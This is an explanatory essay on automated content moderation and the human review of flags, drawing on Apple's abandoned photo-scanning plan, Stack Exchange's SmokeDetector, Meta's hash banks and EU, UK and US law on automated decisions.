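| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Violations missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95 | 1,000 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 44% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

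At a threshold of 0.98, most flags are right, but the classifier misses half the gun sellers. With two thresholds, the service can remove the 60 items above 0.98 immediately and send the other 1,035 to reviewers. Ten of those 60 removals are mistakes, so a removal shouldn't lead to a penalty until somebody has checked it.

Another method is to wait for several flags on the same account. If each of Pinhole's two million members has stored 1,000 innocent photographs, and a classifier wrongly flags one photograph in 10,000, the chance that a given member has at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. About 190,000 members would have at least one false flag, but only about 300 would have three or more, and probably nobody would have five. However, a threshold of five flags would also miss a member with four real violations.

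These figures assume that false flags are independent, meaning that one mistake on an account makes another no more likely. In practice they come in clusters. A member who sells shop mannequins may post forty photographs of them under the same pink light. If the classifier mistakes the first for a naked person, it will probably make the same mistake about the rest, so a rule that waits for five flags would give her almost no protection.

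Pinhole could count near-identical photographs once and require flags from different days. It could also have a second program check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled pictures may both misclassify mannequins.

### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known child sexual abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. It never launched the system, but the design is useful because it divided the power to flag so finely. Apple (2021) set out the stages in a review of the system's security:

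1. Child-safety organisations supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple uses only those hashes that at least two organisations, in countries under different governments, have submitted independently.
2. When a phone uploads a photograph, a program called NeuralHash computes its hash and compares it with an encrypted copy of the list. The phone can't read the result. It attaches the result to the photograph in an encrypted record.
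3. Apple's servers can't open these records, or even count the matches, until an account passes a threshold of about 30. They can then open only the records for matching photographs, each of which contains something like a low-resolution copy.
4. A second, independent hashing program checks those copies.
5. A person looks at them. Only if they show child abuse does Apple disable the account and report it to the American clearinghouse, NCMEC.

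Apple first planned to rely on NCMEC's list alone. After people objected, it added the rule about several countries and made the threshold public, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*.

Apple chose its threshold of 30 by a calculation like the one for Pinhole's members. It ran NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that showed no abuse and got three false matches. It also tested about 500,000 pornographic images of adults and got none. To be cautious, it assumed one false match per million photographs. Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 33. At the assumed rate, an innocent person with 100,000 photographs would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false match, so a threshold of one would have been useless. With a threshold of 30, Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account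 below one in a trillion.

Apple's one-in-a-trillion estimate of the chance of wrongly flagging an account assumes that false matches happen independently. An attacker could break that assumption by sending someone 30 innocent-looking pictures, each altered to match the list of known child abuse images, which is why Apple added a second hashing program and a human reviewer.

The software and the reviewers were also supposed to restrain each other. A reviewer with a grudge couldn't report an account that hadn't passed the threshold, because reviewers didn't control the matching. Reviewers had to judge for themselves whether a picture showed child abuse instead of trusting the list, and Apple didn't have the original images for them to compare it with. If two governments slipped a photograph of a protest into the list, a reviewer would see a protest and refuse to act, unless the governments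 had coerced the reviewers as well.

The last stage was less careful because the reviewers who confirmed the images would also disable the account and report its owner. One judgement would decide both actions, which Pinhole's rules treat separately.

### The objections and the withdrawal

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper by security researchers on scanning people's own devices, examined Apple's safeguards. The rule about two jurisdictions works only while Apple is willing and able to enforce it. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Governments can also cooperate, and the researchers asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. Anyone who could press Apple to search for other kinds of picture could also press it to lower the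 threshold from 30.

The matching itself proved easy to attack. People extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software in about two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made images whose hashes matched those of quite different images, and had released a tool for making more. Protesters could use such a tool to swamp Apple's system with false matches, and criminals could alter illegal images to avoid a match. In one experiment that the researchers cite, nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of images escape detection by hashing programs of this kind. Loosening the match to catch altered images would flag more innocent ones than people could review.

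Apple's design partly addressed forged matches, because the second hashing program was secret and a human reviewer would see that the pictures were harmless. It did less to address the point about control. Apple promised to publish the threshold and a fingerprint of the whole list with each version of its software, and to let auditors check how it had built the list. Outsiders might then notice a change, but they couldn't prevent it. Apple would still set the threshold, decide whose lists counted and instruct the reviewers. This is the problem of Pinhole's settings manager on a much larger scale, and dividing the work among more programs doesn't solve it.

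Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts. Apple explained why in an August 2023 letter to a child-safety group, which Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reproduces. By then it agreed with much of what its critics had said. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the company could find no practical way to carry out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy. He argued that searching for one kind of content would create pressure to search for others, and added that scanning on other platforms had caught innocent people who had only shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

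Not flagging also harms people. West Virginia is suing Apple over its failure to use available detection technology. In *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*, the state's Attorney General's Office alleges that Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, compared with 1.47 million from Google and more than 30.6 million from Meta. The companies run different services, so this large gap doesn't measure what Apple's abandoned system would have found. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a separate proposed class action brought by two people. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the judge found that no existing law requires companies to search for such images proactively, and said that lawmakers should deal with the problem.

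### SmokeDetector and the last human flag

Volunteers on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, let a program cast some of the flags needed to delete a post, but normally not all of them.

For years, the Stack Exchange network automatically deleted a post once it received six spam flags. Stack Overflow's *How does spam protection work on Stack Exchange?* (2020) describes how a volunteer group called Charcoal built SmokeDetector to find spam faster. The program reads every new or edited post, tests it against a long list of suspicious patterns, and puts likely spam in a chat room where people can check it. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a person looks at each reported post before flagging it.

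In 2017 Charcoal began to cast flags automatically through the accounts of volunteers who had opted in. Charcoal's *Autoflagging* explains the conditions. The system weights each pattern by how often it has been right. Volunteers choose how much weight a post needs before the system may use their account, but that threshold must have been at least 99.75% accurate over at least 1,000 past posts. They remain responsible for flags cast in their name. Anyone with SmokeDetector privileges can stop all automatic flagging with one command, but only an administrator can restart it. This is a sensible way to divide an emergency power, because an unnecessary stop does little harm.

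Charcoal's *A machine can flag spam automatically. Can it do it better?* reports that the group automatically flagged 29,592 posts, of which 66 weren't spam, a precision of about 99.8%. The later Stack Overflow article reproduces a table with 29,403 flags, 29,187 of them helpful, and gives the accuracy as 99.71%, although those totals work out at 99.3%. Charcoal quotes an accuracy of 95.4% for human flaggers across the network. This comparison slightly favors the machine, because it flags only posts that are almost certainly spam and leaves the harder ones to people.

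Each extra automatic flag saves time. Charcoal cast a random number of flags, from one to five, on each of about 300 posts and found that those with five disappeared almost five times as fast as those with three. It proposed raising its limit from three to five of the six flags needed to remove a post. By 2020 it was casting four on the posts it was most confident about. Even five would leave one flag to a person, though that person might click without much thought, which is a problem for the review stage.

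The arrangement became weaker when the company added its own program. By January 2026 a post needed only four flags for deletion, and SmokeDetector cast up to three. Stack Overflow then proposed a model that would add one of the four when it strongly suspected spam, and would delete the post outright when it was almost certain. A user pointed out that three flags from SmokeDetector and one from the model make four. The two programs could therefore delete a post that no person had seen while each stayed within its own limit, even if the model wasn't confident enough to delete the post alone. The simplest remedy is to require at least one of the four flags to come from a person.

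Other users objected to outright deletion. In the trial, the model would have deleted seven posts that the company's records counted as legitimate. A staff member reviewed them and judged that five were spam and only one was a real mistake. He also argued that automatic deletion spares people from having to look at spam. The critics worried that a mistaken deletion could go unnoticed, especially as the poster also loses 100 reputation points, the site's measure of standing. One suggested having moderators review every such deletion afterwards and withholding the penalty until they had. The company switched the model on with outright deletion included and promised that staff would monitor it closely.

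### Members' reports and mass reporting

A member's report should be reviewed, but it shouldn't restrict the person reported. The platform can still help the member who made it immediately. According to Zhang and colleagues, reporting an account on X also blocks it for the member who reported it. That member no longer has to see the account, and nobody else loses anything if the report was mistaken.

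The number of reports is a poor guide to whether they are right. Weibo fans organised reports to silence their idols' critics. Zhang and colleagues also mention Taylor Swift's fans, who justifiably reported fake pornographic images of her on X. The two campaigns look alike to the platform until somebody opens the posts. Pinhole therefore treats 5,000 reports of one photograph as a single flag. The reports can move the photograph up the queue, because many people evidently care about it, but they can't hide it.

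Some forum software gives reports more power. On Discourse, enough flags hide a post from other users. According to Discourse, the author can restore the post by editing it, but if users flag it again, a moderator has to restore it. If the author doesn't edit the post and no moderator intervenes, the default settings delete it after 30 days. On a small forum whose only moderator is away for the summer, a few annoyed users could get a harmless post hidden and then deleted just because time passed. A forum can avoid this by turning off automatic deletion.

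### Trusted flaggers and the police

Some outside organisations report more reliably than the average user. Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets national regulators grant trusted flagger status to organisations that show expertise in finding illegal content, independence from the platforms, and care and accuracy in their reports. Platforms must give priority to a trusted flagger's notices within its field and decide on them without undue delay, but the platform still makes the decision. If a flagger sends too many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can suspend or revoke the status.

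In practice, priority can still turn into a power to decide. If a group that specialises in reporting fake medicines is right 95 times out of 100, a busy reviewer will be tempted to accept its notices without reading them. Pinhole could guard against this by hiding the sender's name on some of those notices and comparing reviewers' decisions with and without the name.

Police referrals are harder to handle, because a company may find it difficult to refuse an officer. The Oversight Board's *UK Drill Music* (2022) reports figures the Board obtained through a freedom of information request. Between June 2021 and May 2022, London's Metropolitan Police made 286 requests for social media and streaming companies to review or remove music. Companies removed content after 255 of them, or 89%. Meta received 21 of the requests for its platforms and removed content after 14.

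The companies may have checked each request and agreed so often because the police chose their cases well. But all 286 requests concerned drill, a style of rap that the Board notes is particularly popular among young Black British people. A reviewer who sees one request at a time can't notice such a pattern, so a platform should also review its police referrals as a group.

The case before the Board concerned a track that referred to a 2017 shooting. According to Androbreak's *Meta's Oversight Board told Instagram to reinstate drill music video*, Instagram manually removed 52 posts containing the track, and automated systems removed it 112 more times. The musician appealed, and a reviewer outside the specialist escalation team restored the track. A week later, after another police request, the company removed it again. Meta told the Board that users can't appeal to the Board against decisions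 taken "at escalation", so the police request had moved the case to a channel with fewer ways to challenge the outcome. A referral should go through the ordinary queue with its label attached, and the user should have the same right of appeal as anyone else.

### Shared lists and the Colombian police cartoon

Automated systems can repeat one decision 112 times because platforms keep hashes of banned images in a list, often called a bank. One judgement deals with every later copy, so moderators don't have to look at the same beheading again and again, but any mistake also affects every later copy.

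Stack Exchange has a tool that compares new posts with the last 100 posts deleted as spam on the same site and the last 500 across the network. If a new post is almost identical to one of these, the tool deletes it immediately, as Stack Exchange explains in a follow-up. If somebody wrongly deletes a good post as spam, the tool could delete similar posts too. But the lists are short, so newer spam soon replaces the good post.

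Meta's banks have no such automatic limit, and the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes the result of one wrong entry. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Reviewers later mistakenly added the image to a bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, Meta's software matched the cartoon to that entry and removed it. Only three people had viewed it by then, and nobody had reported it.

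The user appealed, but the reviewer kept the post down under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta had also removed identical copies posted by other people. Of the 215 users who appealed those removals, 210 (98%) won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank. Each successful appeal restored one post while the bank kept triggering removals of others. Meta corrected the entry and reversed the remaining removals, strikes and restrictions only after the Board had taken up the case.

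Meta barred the Board from publishing how many people lost posts. If one in twenty affected users appealed, 215 appeals would mean 4,300 removals.

As a safeguard, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter that bank. If each wrongly approves one image in fifty, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve one in 2,500, so a bank built from a million such decisions would still contain about 400 mistakes. The errors may not be independent, since two reviewers who don't recognise the crest or know about the protests could easily misread the cartoon in the same way. Meta's software also detected the successful appeals and alerted its engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people who were able to review it.

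The two reviewers had judged an image, but the bank applied their judgement to posts and people they had never seen. For child abuse images this is mostly acceptable, because the material is illegal almost wherever it appears. But a gang's emblem may appear in a recruitment post, a news report or a joke, and the hash will match in all three. That is why Pinhole removes a photograph at once if it matches a known abuse image, but sends matches with other banned images to a reviewer.

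Meta accepted part of the Board's advice. It says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expects more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses enforcement against an image after a few successful appeals, if they are a reasonable share of the total, so that reviewers can check the entry. Reviewers can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. For some established banks, teams already pick out entries with many appeals within 48 hours.

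Pinhole could stop a hash from removing anything once three appeals against it have succeeded, as long as at least a third of the appeals decided were successful. If Meta had applied that rule to the cartoon, the bank would probably have stopped removing it after the third or fourth appeal, given the rate at which appeals succeeded. A reviewer would then have to restore the posts already removed, including those of users who never complained, and cancel the strikes issued for them.

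The Board also asked Meta to publish how often each policy's banks contain images that don't belong there. Meta declined, arguing that figures for one component would be confusing without context, because a later stage may correct an earlier mistake. That can happen, but in the Colombian case 210 corrections at the appeal stage left the bank unchanged. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell how unusual that case was.

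## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Software removed the Colombian cartoon, and people heard the appeals only afterward. European Union law generally lets platforms take down posts in that order. But for decisions that seriously affect someone's life, such as closing the account a driver uses to find passengers, it usually requires a person to decide first.

The timing of human review matters because most people never appeal. Suppose Pinhole's software wrongly suspends 1,000 members in a year, and 50 of them appeal. Even if the appeal reviewers never make a mistake, 950 innocent members stay suspended. If reviewers instead checked every suspension before it took effect and caught only 60% of the mistakes, they would spare 600 members. But they would also have to check the correct suspensions, which would take much more work.

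### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets a platform remove a post or suspend an account automatically, as long as it discloses the automation. The disclosure duties appear in *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of Articles 11 to 48. Article 14 requires a platform's terms to describe its moderation tools, including any algorithmic decision-making and human review. Article 17 requires the platform to give a statement of reasons to any user whose post or account it restricts, and the statement must mention any use of software to find the content or make the decision.

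Platforms don't owe this statement to people who send deceptive commercial content in bulk. This is the DSA's own exception for spam, and it covers only the duty to explain.

A person has to be involved once the user complains. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge a removal or suspension through the platform's own free complaints system. According to the text Hannes Snellman reproduces, the platform must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means.

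Supervising is a looser duty than deciding. Suppose an AI agent drafts answers to 500 complaints a day, and one employee approves them in batches of 50. Pinhole could say that she supervises the agent, but it would struggle to show that she, rather than the software, decided any particular complaint. Article 20 doesn't specify how much she has to do. It also doesn't require her to be new to the case, so Pinhole's rule that someone else must hear the appeal goes further than the DSA. Small companies are mostly exempt from Article 20, and Pinhole, with ten reviewers on a shift, might be one of them.

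Article 23 requires a platform to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must judge each case on its facts, including the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user has posted, and how serious they are. A rule that suspends everyone at three strikes is based only on the number, so it treats a user with three illegal posts out of five like one with three out of 9,000. Software could also account for the share, and Article 23 doesn't require a person to make the judgement.

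### Article 22 of the GDPR

A platform can follow the DSA and still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has published guidelines on how the two laws interact. Finding and removing illegal content may involve processing personal data, and so may handling users' notices and complaints (EDPB, 2025).

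Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

The second condition excludes much of moderation. Removing one holiday photograph would rarely be significant enough, but closing the account through which a wedding photographer finds all her customers probably would be. A member who loses ten years of family pictures is a harder case, because the loss is serious but doesn't affect her income or legal position. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a company that loses its account has to rely on the DSA or its contract.

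A platform may take a significant decision automatically only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the platform relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. These exceptions therefore let a platform sanction her before a human reviews the decision.

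Platforms are most likely to argue about the word "necessary". Pinhole could say that it can't run a photo service for its members without automatically closing batches of spam accounts. The argument is much weaker for established members, whose cases ten reviewers can handle. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it, which would make the contract exception much easier to use.

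### The SCHUFA judgment

A case about credit scores suggests that Article 22 could apply to a platform even if its software only flags accounts and its staff decide. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a loan applicant, OQ, whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general account and argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

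The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person, according to the South African law firm Michalsons. The German firm Noerr reports that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), an academic commentary on Verfassungsblog, notes that the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

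If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court wanted to close that gap. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so the article applies even if nobody objects. It left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception for credit scoring.

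The court has not ruled on moderation flags, so applying its reasoning to them is an inference. Suppose Pinhole's classifier proposes 1,000 suspensions a month, and reviewers confirm 985. The reviewers see a score, such as 0.93, and the member's recent photographs, but not what produced the score. A suspended wedding photographer could argue that the reviewers draw so strongly on the flag that it is the real decision, whatever Pinhole calls it. If a court agreed, Pinhole would need one of the three exceptions.

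Pinhole would have two good replies. First, SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas Pinhole runs both the classifier and the review team, so the member can get her explanation from one place. Second, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers relied on the software. If 98.5% of the flags are right, careful reviewers who ignored the score would also confirm 98.5% of them.

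The second reply depends on whether reviewers reject the wrong flags. If 15 of the 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers reject those 15, they are deciding for themselves. If 200 are wrong and reviewers still reject only 15, the classifier effectively decides nearly every case. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so neither Pinhole nor a court could use it to tell which is happening.

### Uber's two reviewers

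Amsterdam's courts have considered whether staff really made the decision to close accounts. Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings, to confirm or rule out fraud.

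On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than many platforms offer. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that in 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted it as meaningful human intervention, partly because the two employees had to agree.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the drivers in April 2023. The risk team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Uber had described its procedure but hadn't explained how the employees had influenced these particular decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. It had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

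The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It found that Uber had decided these three cases solely by automated means and had breached Article 22. The quoted translation is by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court thought this made real human involvement plausible. The interview gave staff information the software didn't have and a chance to change their minds.

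*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, cites European regulators' test that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must carry out the review. Uber's account of its team might have met that test, but the account failed because Uber had too little evidence of what the team did in the drivers' cases.

Platforms should therefore record more than approvals. Uber might still have lost even if it had produced two approval records like Pinhole's for each driver. Pinhole should also record what the reviewer checked beyond the flag, what the member said, and why the reviewer accepted or rejected her explanation. It should keep the cases reviewers cleared, since they are the best evidence that a reviewer can refuse.

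Metikoš also criticises the court's holding that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the algorithm covers only solely automated decisions. A driver may have no such right if a person really did decide the case, even with a great deal of help from software. Metikoš prefers the broader interpretation that the Austrian regulator adopted in 2020. Under the court's interpretation, a company that adds a genuine reviewer gains a reason to keep its software secret.

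For the three successful drivers, the court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and roughly how it had weighed them. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not obeyed the order for two drivers, and the drivers' union ADCU put the resulting penalties at €584,000.

### Temporary and hidden restrictions

Uber's next case concerned milder measures but cost it far more. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, France's privacy regulator. The Dutch authority said some drivers had permanently lost access because of low customer ratings. It also objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, because no person had been involved and drivers couldn't earn anything while their accounts were blocked.

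Uber says it will appeal, Sterling reports for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many drivers Uber temporarily suspended.

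If the decision is upheld on appeal, platforms will have to be more careful with holds. For most Pinhole members, a 48-hour pause on uploads is an annoyance and probably not a significant effect in law. But a wedding photographer who has promised a couple their pictures by Monday could lose the customer. For accounts that sell work, Pinhole could automatically hold only the flagged photograph and require a reviewer's decision before pausing the whole account.

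A restriction can count as a decision even when the user can still log in. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) describes the case of Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student with a paid account on X. In October 2023, he accused the European Commission in a post of spreading misinformation about its proposed law against child sexual abuse material. X then stopped showing his account in search suggestions without telling him, a practice known as shadow banning.

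Mekić asked for his data and received several replies that didn't properly explain the restriction. In January 2024, three months after the post, X's representative wrote that the post had prompted a temporary restriction on his account, which X had lifted after investigating further and finding that the post broke no rules. A reviewer eventually cleared this hold, but X didn't notify Mekić when it began or give him a date by which it would end.

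Mekić won two cases in July 2024. In one, the Amsterdam District Court held that hiding an account is a restriction that requires a statement of reasons under the DSA, and that X's messages to him were inadequate. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) believes this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA. The court didn't object to automatic moderation itself, since X could have complied with Article 17 by promptly explaining what its software had done and how to challenge it.

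In the other case, which was about the GDPR, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision that led to the shadow ban, including the factors involved and any reputation scores or labels on Mekić's account. X had a month to comply and faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day after that, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a Belgian court has also ruled against Meta for failing to tell a user about automated decisions.

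### People who work through platforms

Drivers and couriers will soon have a clearer rule. Under Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to equally harmful decisions. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees. Nobody has to prove that the decision had a significant effect or was solely automated, which avoids most of the argument over Article 22.

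Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff need the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection, a reviewer with a target for agreeing with the software might risk her job by clearing too many cases. The Directive also requires a person to decide on a suspension before it takes effect. Under Article 11, the worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension begins. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

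Because the word "restrict" also covers temporary measures, a platform can't let software block a driver at night and have staff review the case in the morning. If a passenger reports at 2 a.m. that a driver is drunk, somebody has to be on duty to suspend him. A large taxi platform can afford night staff, but a small delivery service may find it difficult.

The Directive applies only to platforms that organise paid work at a customer's request, so a photographer who sells prints from her Pinhole page would probably fall outside it. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own laws, and until a country does so, workers there must rely mainly on the GDPR.

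### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A platform in the UK can therefore ban a user automatically and involve a person only if the user asks, whereas EU law would often require a person to decide on the ban.

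Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, religion or political opinions. These limits could affect moderation, because an extremism classifier may infer people's political opinions from the rallies they photograph.

The new articles treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about a person. Ministers can also make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful. In guidance on the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, had already addressed token reviewers by asking whether somebody reviews the decision before it takes effect and has the discretion to change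 it. A Pinhole reviewer who has 30 seconds and a target of 95% agreement would formally have that discretion but little chance to use it.

Ofcom's rules on detected content have a different purpose, to check the accuracy of the detection system. Its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023 recommend that certain services use hash matching to find known child abuse images, and that people review an appropriate proportion of the matches, though Ofcom doesn't set a percentage. Services should review more matches if their matching is less accurate, and give priority to the matches most likely to be wrong. Services may choose other methods, but a service that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover.

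Suppose a service gets 10,000 matches a month, reviews 500 at random and finds that 25 are wrong. It can estimate that about 5% of all its matches are wrong, including roughly 475 of the 9,500 that nobody has reviewed. The sample shows that the matching needs fixing, but it doesn't identify those 475 images or help the people who uploaded them. Douek would probably approve of the emphasis on the system, but a user who has lost her account still needs someone to look at her case.

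### The United States

US federal law has no general requirement that platforms have a person review a removal or ban, either before it takes effect or on appeal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over moderation, and the First Amendment limits how far states can control what private platforms publish. Some local rules protect particular groups. Seattle, for example, requires human review when app companies deactivate the accounts of delivery drivers and certain other workers.

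A platform that promises human review may have to provide it even when no law requires such review. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and that could include a platform that falsely claims a person approves every ban.

| Law | Decision covered | Human before or after the sanction | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | The platform's answer to a complaint about a removal, restriction or suspension | After, if the user complains | Users, including businesses, except on most small platforms |
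| GDPR, Article 22, general rule | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before | Individuals |
| GDPR, Article 22, contract and consent exceptions | The same decisions, made automatically | After, if the person asks | Individuals |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account | Before, and again after if the worker asks | People who work through labour platforms, including the self-employed, once national law applies |
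| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Usually after, if the person asks; tighter limits for sensitive data | Individuals |
| Ofcom's codes of practice | Hash matches with known child abuse images | Either, for a proportion of matches | Users in general, through a more accurate system |
| US federal law | No general rule | Neither | Nobody in general |

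## Making human review a real check

Many of these laws don't specify how much a person must do before a decision counts as hers. This depends on what the reviewer can see, how long she has and whether she can safely say no. For example, the gun-sale classifier described earlier raises 95 true flags and 1,000 false ones a day. Suppose a person now reviews every flag, and the service disables an account whenever she confirms one.

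### What a reviewer needs

If the classifier flags a photograph of a rifle on a kitchen table, the reviewer needs the photograph itself, with its caption and comments, because an AI agent's summary may leave out the line explaining that the rifle is a prop for a school play. She also needs the exact wording of the rule. A rule against selling guns may or may not cover air rifles, antiques and spare parts, and a reviewer who works from memory will have to guess.

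The reviewer also needs to know about the account. The owner may run a theatrical supply shop, or a thief may have taken over the account last night. The sign-in history, other recent posts and any reply from the owner would help her tell which. Her screen should not show old flags that nobody confirmed, because ten unchecked suspicions look like a record of proven violations.

Reviewers can't decide many cases without context. For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked 500 comments that Google's raters had already judged, but the researchers couldn't see the surrounding page or conversation. They couldn't judge 15% of the comments the raters had found harmless. For example, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" might be a threat or a remark about a video game.

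Two minutes may be enough to judge a post, but reviewing all this to decide about an account more realistically takes three. At that rate, the 1,095 daily flags take about 55 hours to review, a full day's casework for nine reviewers.

Finally, the reviewer has to be free to reject a flag. If she can confirm one alone but needs a manager's signature to clear it, she doesn't fully hold the power to approve. Pinhole's target of 95% agreement would limit her in the same way, so it's better to score reviewers on test cases with known answers.

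### What deference costs

A careful reviewer might confirm 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. She would then disable about 90 gun sellers and 50 innocent users a day. More than a third of the people she locked out would have done nothing wrong, even though she decided 95% of cases correctly.

Now suppose she starts to trust the classifier and confirms 30% of the false flags. She disables 300 innocent users a day, more than three for every gun seller, and her approvals look the same in the log.

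A second reviewer could recheck each confirmed case. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, the second would catch 95% of the 50 wrongful bans.

| Review arrangement | Gun sellers disabled | Innocent users disabled | Reviewing hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 95 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One careful reviewer | 90 | 50 | 55 |
| One reviewer who defers to the classifier | 90 | 300 | 55 |
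| Two careful, independent reviewers | 86 | About 3 | 62 |

The second review adds only seven hours, because it covers just the 140 cases that the first reviewer confirmed. It also lets four or five more gun sellers go.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images made up of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave some of them wrong advice about one type of image. Participants without the advice misclassified 4% of those images, while those who received it misclassified 32% to 35%. Warning participants that the system could err made little difference while they were using it.

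The effect also lasted. When the participants continued without the system, they got 15% of the same type of image wrong if they had received the warning and 24% wrong if they had not. People who had never had advice got 6% wrong. If reviewers learn a classifier's mistakes in the same way, those who have worked on its flags for months may repeat them when they decide appeals, even if the appeals screen shows no score.

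Expertise gives some protection against wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

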